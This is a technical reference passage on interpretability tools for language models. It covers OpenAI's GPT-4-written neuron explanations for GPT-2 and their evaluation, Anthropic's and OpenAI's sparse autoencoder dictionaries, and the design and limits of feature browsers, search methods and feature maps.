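The last result is discouraging for OpenAI, which eventually wanted to check its largest models for problems such as dishonesty. But it doesn't show that larger models have less readable neurons, because the score also depends on the explainer's ability. Researchers audited GPT-2 XL's neurons again in 2026, when much stronger models were available to read them.

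### What the viewer offered

OpenAI put the results on a public website where visitors could look up a neuron and see its activations and explanation. It also released the underlying data. OpenAI's notes on the release, of which the software index Ecosyste.ms has a copy, list several kinds of information for each neuron:

- passages with the highest activations, passages from several lower parts of the range, and a completely random sample
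- the explanation with its score and the simulated activations
- the tokens with the highest average activation
- the tokens and the other neurons with which it has its strongest positive and negative connections

The simulated activations let a reader see where an explanation goes wrong, which a score alone can't show. In the example above, they would reveal that the explanation goes wrong on "right". Only the random passages show how a neuron behaves on ordinary text.

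The connections let a visitor move from one neuron's page to the pages of later neurons it might influence. OpenAI calculated each connection by multiplying the weights that lead out of the earlier neuron by the weights that lead into the later one, with a scaling factor in between. Because this calculation uses only weights, it can produce a strong link between two neurons that are never active on the same text.

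Bills and colleagues report several discoveries, including neurons for similes and two they called the "pattern break" and "don't stop" neurons. They found many of the less obvious ones, including the simile neurons, by comparing GPT-4's explanations with a simple table that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone. Where the explanation does much better than the table, the neuron probably depends on context. This comparison helps readers choose which of the 307,200 neuron pages to read, but it requires a score for every explanation, even if the score is imperfect.

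GPT-4 also helped to organise the collection. The researchers turned each explanation into a list of numbers, grouped similar lists, and asked GPT-4 to name each group (quoted in Willison, 2023). Someone who browses by group therefore relies on a machine-written summary of other machine-written summaries, and any mistake in the explanations carries over to the groups. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed early on that the explanations tended to be too broad.

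In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it had computed the activations with a slightly different activation function from GPT-2's own. In GPT-2 Small, half of the values were off by less than 0.01, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. The company said the model's behaviour was very similar either way, so the error probably changed few explanations. Visitors could not have noticed it from the pages. By then the data was also on Neuronpedia, which began as a reference site and soon became a game about explaining neurons.

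### Testing the best explanations on new sentences

The model that wrote the explanations also scored them, using very little text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's method at its best by checking 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

The researchers made two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. For the second, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

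The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and 50% of the words on which they were active fit. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, which correspond to sensitivity and specificity in the first section of this reference. The explanations averaged 0.56 on F1, a measure that combines the two figures on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations paired with neurons at random averaged 0.00, so GPT-4 had clearly learned something about these neurons, but a reader who relied on its explanations would often be wrong.

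The mistakes varied. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", so it seems to have responded partly to the preposition. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about as active on words for large ones, such as "drastic" and "enormous". When a neuron was active on words outside its explanation, those words were usually unrelated to the explanation but shared a theme of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

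The test was strict in one respect, since it counted any activation above zero as active. GPT-4 had written its explanations from strong activations, and weak ones are often less specific, as with Anthropic's Arabic feature. Some of the words that activated the neuron without fitting the explanation may therefore have activated it only weakly. But the low threshold doesn't explain why the neuron was inactive on 36% of the words that did fit, and a higher threshold could only have increased that percentage.

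An explanation with a score above 0.8 can still be wrong often because OpenAI calculated each score from only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

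Among the 300 explanations, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had scores near the top, so the scores may still be useful over their whole range, but a visitor can't use the difference between 0.82 and 0.95 to decide which explanation to trust.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers could record a neuron's activation on that prompt, then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the neuron carried the year through the model, the output should change from 2024 to 2001.

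Because a single neuron might be too weak to do this, they worked with groups of neurons. They chose six broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of all the explanations. For each concept they chose two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of a country. They selected neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's explanation for that concept had scored, at random, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test sentences.

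Changing neurons chosen by their explanations altered the output about as often as changing neurons chosen at random. The one exception was numbers, where the explanations still did much worse than the third method. In the first layer, replacing a fifth of the neurons, chosen by the third method, produced 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The layer therefore did contain neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the explanations did poorly at identifying them. Even so, a fifth of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

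OpenAI did not claim that its explanations describe causes. It listed as a limitation that the method explains a neuron only in terms of the text it responds to. A neuron that is active on full stops might help later layers predict a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Visitors to the viewer can easily forget this, because "words related to numbers" also sounds like a description of a neuron that the model uses for arithmetic.

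OpenAI also warned that the explanations describe correlations, so even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found something similar in BERT. A short phrase may be unable to capture a complicated neuron at all, and GPT-4's phrases were often vague. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of them contain "related to", and ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza.

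According to The Decoder, the researchers also recognised that using a stronger model to explain a weaker one is questionable if nobody knows whether the stronger model can be trusted. They hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could eventually write the explanations, although less capable models had written worse ones in their experiments.

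## From neurons to dictionary features: Anthropic's 2023 browser

Although a stronger explainer than GPT-4 might have improved many of OpenAI's labels, no explainer can write a short, accurate label for a neuron as polysemantic as the one that responds to academic citations and Korean text. Researchers at Anthropic therefore looked for better units to browse. They first designed networks to have clearer neurons. This only partly worked, so they went back to ordinary networks and searched for units other than neurons.

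### Attempts to build clearer neurons

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced an activation function for language models in which large values suppress small ones. For example, a group of neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 gets activations of roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The researchers hoped that this would push each concept onto its own neuron. To test this, some of them examined 660 neurons for a minute or two each, without knowing which network each neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. About 35% of neurons in ordinary networks met this standard, compared with about 60% in most of the new networks. The gain was much smaller in the largest network, where the share rose from 33% to 42%.

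The new function also seemed to hide some overlapping concepts by shrinking them to small activations, which a later step in the network scaled up again. The evaluators had judged only the strongest activations, so they would have missed this. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues wrote they had become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

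Bricken and colleagues then trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a text is always in one of four equally common contexts, each with its own next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere. Its average loss, the standard measure of prediction error, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

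### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations, rewrites them as a list of feature activations, and rebuilds the original numbers from that list. The encoder does the rewriting:

**f** = ReLU(*E*(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

Here **x** is the list of neuron activations and **b** is a constant. *E* is a table of weights with one row per feature, **c** holds one further constant per feature, and ReLU changes negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

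**x̂** = *D***f** + **b**

The columns of *D* are the feature directions **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, so this is the same sum of features as in the first section of this reference. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, **b** and **c** to reduce the average of

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by *λ*. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature activations smaller.

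We can now add numbers to the earlier example of three concepts in a layer with two neurons. Let **b** be (1, 1), and let the directions be (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. A text about dogs then gives the two neurons activations of 2 and 1, a text about taxes gives 0.5 and 1.87, and a text about rain gives 0.5 and 0.13. Both neurons are active for all three concepts, so neither neuron's page in a browser would be clear.

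For simplicity, let the rows of *E* be the same three directions and let **c** be zero. For the dog text, subtracting **b** from (2, 1) leaves (1, 0). Its dot products with the three rows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Only the dog feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1) exactly.

Feature activations of 2, 1 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 1), because the tax and rain directions add up to (−1, 0). Both descriptions have the same reconstruction loss. With *λ* at 0.1, however, the penalty is 0.4 for the longer description and 0.1 for the one that uses only the dog feature, so training favors the shorter one. The penalty also means that a trained autoencoder tends to understate how active its features are. A dog activation of 0.95, for example, would give a total loss of 0.0975, slightly below the 0.1 for the exact answer.

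If the text is about both dogs and taxes, the encoder finds the right two features but gives each an activation of only 0.5. If it is about all three subjects, the directions cancel out and the neurons have the same activations as for a text about none of them. The method therefore depends on concepts rarely occurring together.

In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the autoencoder has to learn them in training. Training uses only the layer's activations, not the model's output. Researchers can therefore check a feature by seeing whether it also has a sensible effect on the output, which the autoencoder was not trained to produce.

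### Rating features against neurons

Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023. They had trained a model with one layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of its activations. The resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 features were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left these 460 out of their ratings.

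Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 bands of equal width and sampled examples from all of them. Jermyn formed an interpretation of the unit and scored each band he was given on five items:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
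- how well the most active tokens fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted output tokens fitted it (0 to 3)
- whether any promoted tokens that didn't fit had clearly weaker effects (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum is 14, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit can't earn the point on the fourth item. Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 units. (*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to the research, mistakes the 412 bands for 412 units.) The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form any hypothesis.

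One rater who had worked on the project is a weak basis for exact figures, but a small sample would not easily explain a 12-point gap. The result for neurons also fits the earlier study, since a 35% pass rate means the median neuron fails. The rating mostly measures coherence. A unit can score 11 points without any for its promoted tokens, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A feature could therefore score well even if the model didn't use it.

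The team also had Anthropic's Claude 2 write a label for each unit and predict activations from the label, much as GPT-4 had done for OpenAI. Claude's predictions were better for features than for neurons. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights of the model they were studying, which removes what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. These features had a higher median score than the real ones. Many were active on one particular token, such as "span" or "file", which made them very easy to describe and predict. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

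In another test, Claude used a unit's label to predict whether the unit would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. For the shuffled model, it did no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence that the features affect what the model does, because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's outputs.

The sampling of passages also affected the activation scores. When the researchers weighted the passages to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. Most features are active on fewer than one token in a thousand, so a label that wrongly predicts activity on even a few ordinary tokens gets a very low score.

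### Three browsers

Anthropic released three browsers with the paper. The main one has pages for the features of 90 dictionaries. Another lists every feature active on each token of 25 passages. The third is a two-dimensional map of the 4,096 features and 512 from a smaller dictionary. It places features with similar directions close together, although a flat map distorts some distances. Broad features from the smaller dictionary appear near the narrower ones they split into in the larger dictionary.

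The view of whole texts shows which features are active together on a token, which unit pages don't show. For example, a reader can see that a second Arabic feature covers the prefix "al-", which the first one misses.

Visitors can also open pages for the model's neurons and for the shuffled model's features, and can put features in random order. They can then roughly repeat Jermyn's comparison themselves, without relying on the features the researchers chose to discuss.

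### Design of the unit page

The most important choice on the unit page is to show examples from several ranges of activation as well as the top. This guards against the error that Elhage and colleagues had recognised in their own test. It also partly guards against the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where top examples gave a misleading impression of what a neuron responds to, but it can't reveal a pattern that appears only in another dataset. OpenAI's viewer had already included weaker examples, but its scores used only top and random passages. For a rarely active feature, such a score mostly measures whether a label separates strong activations from zero.

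The bands have equal width, so a page can underrepresent weak activations. Suppose a feature reaches a maximum of 10 and is active on 1,000 tokens, 900 of them below 1. If a page has ten bands with five examples each, only 5 of the 50 examples come from those 900 tokens. If it has ten groups with equal numbers of tokens instead, 45 of the 50 do. Equal-width bands suit a reader studying the feature's influence, because stronger activations change the output more, while equal-sized groups better show a typical token on which the feature is active.

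*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's later work, suggests printing the share of activations next to each band, which would let readers correct for the difference. EleutherAI later used equal groups in one of its methods for scoring labels. But *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, still describes looking at the inputs that activate a feature most as a way to check that it has a single meaning.

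Bricken and colleagues found that passages from the stronger activation bands fitted their interpretations of features better. They suggest that a learned direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, so that the feature also responds weakly to other things. If so, a few odd passages in the weakest bands don't make the whole interpretation wrong.

The page also shows how ablating a feature changes the model's predictions, so readers don't have to infer the feature's effect from the text that activates it. An orange background marks the tokens on which the feature is active. A blue underline marks a token that the model would have predicted less well without the feature, and a red underline marks one that it would have predicted better. Since the model predicts the next token, an underline often comes just after an orange token. The underlines, unlike the list of promoted tokens, come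 from running the model.

The list of promoted tokens is still a useful check, especially near the top. One feature is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and promotes the full stop that follows it. A feature in a second model is active on almost exactly the same tokens (correlation 0.98), but the two features' effects across the whole vocabulary are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token that both features strongly promote, and the researchers regard the other effects as interference from other features.

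*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates what a reader from outside the field can learn from such a page. The top examples for feature 2663 all used the word "God", so the author concluded that the feature represents God. But the promoted tokens included "-zilla" as well as "bless", "forbid" and "damn", and the author correctly inferred that the model wasn't separating the deity from the first half of "Godzilla".

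The same page listed neurons that contribute to the feature, which helps readers check whether the dictionary has merely found a single interpretable neuron. The main contributor was neuron 407, whose machine-written label described non-English text with accented letters. But such lists can be misleadingly short. On a later Neuronpedia page for a feature in GPT-2 Small, the top three neurons account for only about 2% of the feature's total weight.

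Each example shows four tokens on either side of the chosen one. This makes a page quick to scan, but it can hide the cause of an activation if the relevant words came more than four tokens earlier.

### Testing the DNA feature

Feature 2937 is active on long strings of the letters A, T, C and G, the usual notation for DNA. To test its specificity, the researchers needed a measure of DNA that didn't depend on the feature. For a string *s*, they calculated

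log [*P*(*s* | DNA) / *P*(*s*)]

The top of the fraction is the probability of getting the string by choosing each letter at random from the four. For a string of six letters, this is (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. The bottom is the string's probability based on how common its tokens are in general. A positive result means the string is more probable as DNA. The researchers always applied the measure to at least two tokens, because "CAT" alone could be an ordinary word.

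All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the feature and the measure disagreed more often, but the feature was right in all but two of these cases. The measure had missed "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. Visitors can repeat much of this check by reading the examples in each band, although they have to judge what counts as DNA.

Sensitivity is harder to check in the browser. The feature had a correlation of 0.8 with a yes-or-no version of the measure, and the researchers also looked at passages where it was inactive. In one, it did not activate at the start of a DNA sequence but did on the next token. The feature's page doesn't show such passages, and the view of whole texts can help only if DNA appears in one of its 25 passages.

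The page's evidence of the feature's effect is easier to see. The feature most strongly promotes fragments such as "AGT" and "GCC". It is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence begins, and ablating it there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. But to see what the model writes when the feature is held at a high value, a visitor would have to run the model.

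The researchers also looked for the DNA feature among the model's neurons and in a second model with different random starting weights. DNA makes up only a tiny part of the examples for the neuron with the most similar activations. In the second model, they found a DNA feature that had a correlation of 0.92 with the first. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Visitors can compare the pages of matching features, but they can't calculate these correlations from them.

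### How much of the layer the features explain

A dictionary can have many clear features and still leave out much of what the layer does. To measure how much, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded the model's loss. The dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss added by setting all 512 neurons to zero. For example, if the loss were normally 3.0 and rose to 4.0 with the neurons at zero, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

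These percentages are less impressive than they look. Setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reasonable substitute recovers a large share of the loss. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similar percentages by training a model with a small layer from scratch. They also expected the unrecovered loss to involve many rare features, so recovering 79% of the loss doesn't mean finding 79% of the features.

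Neel Nanda repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features made sense. But more than half belonged to a group of very rarely active features, nearly all of which detected the same direction, and he couldn't work out what that direction meant. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published a few weeks before the Anthropic study, gives some evidence from deeper models. It describes a feature active mostly on apostrophes, and others for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". These patterns are simple, and it remained unclear whether the method would find more abstract ones in the models people actually use. Training the autoencoders could also be expensive. For one layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion weights, and Bricken and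 colleagues thought that training it might cost more than training the model itself.

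## Searching and mapping millions of features, 2024 to 2026

Seven months after Anthropic's first feature browsers, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders to find fairly abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. One feature is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug.

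Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a large sample of text. If a browser gave each active feature its own page, reading them all at one minute per page would take about a century of full-time work, so visitors need a way to find the few pages that matter to them.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

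In June 2024, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe how they trained it. Both teams call a feature dead if it is never active in 10 million tokens:

| Model | Features in dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
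| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary therefore has more usable features than Anthropic's largest, although it is half the size. Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. To prevent dead features, they started training with each feature's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as the feature itself, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to rebuild what the others miss. Without such steps, up to 90% of the features in their tests died.

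Neither dictionary is close to complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the measure Anthropic used in 2023, which compares how much the reconstruction worsens predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does. Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model may need billions or trillions of features.

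### What the public could browse

Anthropic published its results as a web article in which the name of almost every feature links to a page with a random sample of its activations. The researchers left out the link for one feature, which is active on descriptions of drugs, violence and abuse, because its examples were too unpleasant. Readers can also explore an interactive map of related features. Sonnet is proprietary, so people outside Anthropic can't test these features on their own text.

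OpenAI's viewer covered only 65,536 of the 16 million GPT-4 features, or about one in 250. *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (Willison, 2024) quotes a notice stating that the examples came from The Pile, a public collection of text, and not from OpenAI's own training data. A feature whose clearest examples are in the private data could therefore look vague or misleading in the viewer, much as BERT's neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset.

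The home page displayed some interesting features, and a button opened one at random. Willison's favourite find was feature 5140, whose examples seemed to mix divine approval, advice to tell a doctor about one's medicines, and reports to the Admiralty. A random button gives a fairer impression of a dictionary than a list of highlights does, but it is almost useless for finding a particular concept.

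### Searching the labels

Users can find a feature by searching the labels. Browsers can look for exact words, but newer tools compare meanings. ConceptViz, by Li and colleagues, uses an OpenAI model to turn each label and the user's query into embeddings, which are vectors of 3,072 numbers. It then ranks the labels by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

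The search compares the query only with the feature's label, not with its activations, so any mistake in the label affects the results. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" can get a high score under OpenAI's 2023 method, but someone searching for phrases of encouragement would probably not find the feature under that label. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific.

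Searches can also return the wrong features when a word has several meanings. In a test described below, a search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. ConceptViz uses a language model to suggest a more precise query, which helps with a word like "interest" but can't correct a bad feature label.

### Searching with prompts

Users can avoid relying on labels by running the model on a suitable text and listing the most active features. Templeton and colleagues did this with the text "The Golden Gate Bridge". On the token "Bridge", the five most active features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. Labels still help readers scan the list quickly.

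This example worked well because the concept has a name and the researchers knew which token to examine. The most active features often concern punctuation, grammar or particular words. For an idea such as "an AI pretending to be good", no single token is an obvious one to examine.

One remedy is to use several prompts and keep only the features that are active on all of them, then remove any that are also active on prompts without the concept. Templeton and colleagues found the second step especially helpful with pictures, which activated a group of features regardless of what they showed. The dictionaries were trained only on text, but many of their features also respond to images. When the researchers used a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by features for places in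 San Francisco, the city's phone numbers, and landmarks and nature trails.

The result depends heavily on the prompts chosen for contrast. If all the prompts with the concept are questions and all the others are statements, a feature for question marks will pass the filter. A suitable feature will be filtered out if it is even slightly active on one of the contrasting prompts. The researchers also compared questions about the model itself with a question about the weather, and found features for robots, consciousness and ghosts. They warn against reading much into this, since a model could use a feature for emotions when it denies having any.

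### Ranking features by their effect

The features most active on a prompt are not necessarily the ones that determine the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which is correctly completed by "Sacramento". They wanted to know which features made that answer more likely than "Albany", the capital of New York.

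One way to find out is to ablate every active feature in turn. The researchers did this here, but it is slow, because it requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. With 15 tokens and 300 features active on each, that would be 4,500 runs. A quicker estimate, called attribution, is

attribution = *f* × (**d** · **g**)

where *f* is the feature's activation and **d** is its direction. The gradient **g** lists how much the gap between the logits for "Sacramento" and "Albany" would grow if each number in the residual stream rose slightly. As an invented example, suppose a comma feature has an activation of 20 and each unit of it widens the gap by 0.01, while a basketball feature has an activation of 3 and each unit widens the gap by 0.2. The comma feature is far more active, but its attribution is 0.2 and the basketball feature's is 0.6.

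For the Kobe Bryant prompt, the five features whose ablation had the largest effect were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Ranked by activation, the Lakers feature was only 70th and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Attribution had a correlation of 0.8 with the effect of ablation.

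The researchers then asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features again ranked highest, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the ranking reflects the steps needed for each answer. This is better evidence than the first example alone, because features merely associated with Bryant should have ranked highly for both questions.

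Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. When they chose a different alternative answer, the ranking brought up features for trivia questions or geography in general, and on some prompts it mostly found features for the input or the output. They suspect that in those cases the important computation happened in layers before or after the middle one, which their dictionaries don't cover. Users also need to know which two answers to compare, so this method suits someone investigating a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues used a similar method on GPT-2 Small and quickly found a feature for profanity. Pushing it to negative values made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

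### Following nearest neighbours

Once a user finds a relevant feature, the browser can list others with similar directions. The closest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are less similar, and those for tourist regions in France and Scotland are less similar still. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern around an immunology feature, whose neighbours included groups of features for infections, vaccines and weakened immune systems, and a separate group for legal and social immunity.

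Looking at a feature's neighbours can lead to features that nobody would have thought to search for. But the user needs a feature to start from, and similarity of direction doesn't show which features the model uses together. The features for Kobe Bryant and California, for example, both contribute to the answer "Sacramento" but need not have similar directions, so a user who looked only at neighbours might never connect them.

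### What a feature map distorts

Feature maps are meant to show all these neighbourhoods at once. Most use UMAP, which also arranged the activation atlas of 2019. UMAP finds each item's nearest neighbours among the original lists of numbers, then places the items as dots on a plane, keeping neighbours close together where possible.

A flat map can't preserve all the distances between features. Four features whose directions are at right angles to one another are all equally far apart, but no four dots on a page can be. If the dots are at the corners of a square, those on a diagonal are 41% farther apart than those on a side, so two of the six pairs wrongly look less related than the others. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a map of a large dictionary contains a huge number of these distortions.

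Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, point out that a map can separate similar features and group dissimilar ones, and that dots may cover one another. In their example, two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP did not keep them together. One example doesn't show how often this happens. Still, someone who wants to know whether two features are related should check their cosine similarity, because their positions on the map aren't conclusive.

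Anthropic's map places features according to their directions, while the map in ConceptViz uses the embeddings of their labels. Two features close together in ConceptViz have similar labels, but their directions and their effects on the model may be quite different. Its topic names, such as "scientific" or "sports", come from common words in the labels, so they too can look convincing when the labels are wrong.

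### A graph of overlapping groups

Yan and colleagues built SAE Semantic Explorer, which puts a UMAP map next to a graph made by a method called ball mapper:

1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick a feature and put every feature within that radius into a group with it.
3. Pick a feature that isn't in a group yet and do the same, until every feature belongs to at least one group.
4. Draw each group as a node, and connect two nodes if they share a feature.

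For example, suppose five features lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7. With a radius of 1, starting from the left, the groups are {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {6, 7}. The graph connects the first two groups because they share a feature, and leaves the third unconnected. The program measured these distances in the original space, so the gap is real. But with a radius of 4, the groups are {0, 1, 2} and {2, 6, 7}, which share a feature, so the gap disappears.

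The graph therefore avoids fitting every distance onto a plane, but it depends on the radius and on the order in which the program picks features. By default, SAE Semantic Explorer shrinks the radius until no node has more than five features. It can place each node at the average position of its features on the UMAP map, but those positions are no more reliable than the map's. The nodes and the connections between them are a better guide than the positions.

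The tool also shows fewer features by retrieving only those whose labels are similar to a list of concepts the user loads. Yan and colleagues used 1,448 everyday concepts and 1,683 academic ones to explore dictionaries with about 65,000 features for each of the 26 layers of a small Gemma 2 model. One node on the border between food and animals contained sugar, honey and bee. In the middle layers, the UMAP map had two large clusters where the graph had several smaller ones, although the limit of five features per node could have contributed to this difference.

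They also traced a path of overlapping groups from mathematics to computer science and took it to illustrate how the model encodes relationships between subjects. The path shows that a chain of similar features exists, but not that the model ever moves along it. In a large collection, small steps can connect features that have little in common. The search for "fox" mentioned earlier used this tool, which placed "wolf" next to the Fox News features. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the automatic labels. They report example analyses but no user study.

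### One San Francisco feature becomes eleven

The features a search can find also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary. Two features replaced it in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower features replaced it in the largest, all with directions close to the original. In this pattern, called feature splitting, a larger dictionary has separate features for different aspects of the city, which lets it rebuild the activations more accurately with few features active at once.

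Splitting makes it hard to identify the page for San Francisco. Someone who opens one of the eleven may think the model has a narrow idea of the city, and someone who ablates that page's feature will remove only part of what the single feature in the small dictionary covered. The method does not determine which level of detail is correct. Larger dictionaries also contain new features, not just narrower versions of existing ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near their San Francisco features, and the smallest had no counterpart nearby.

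### Missing London boroughs

To measure how many concepts their dictionaries cover, Templeton and colleagues used lists of things the model should know. They ran a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote labels for these features, and a person judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. The label "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but replacing "such as" with "especially" was just enough to make it count.

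By this test, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Yet Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, so the information was clearly somewhere in the model.

How often a concept appears in text largely explains whether it has a feature. The researchers checked chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features.

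The definition of a dead feature makes this relationship harder to interpret. If mentions were spread at random, a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million, so a working feature for it could count as dead. The frequencies are also rough, because the researchers searched for words and couldn't always separate different meanings, such as "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb.

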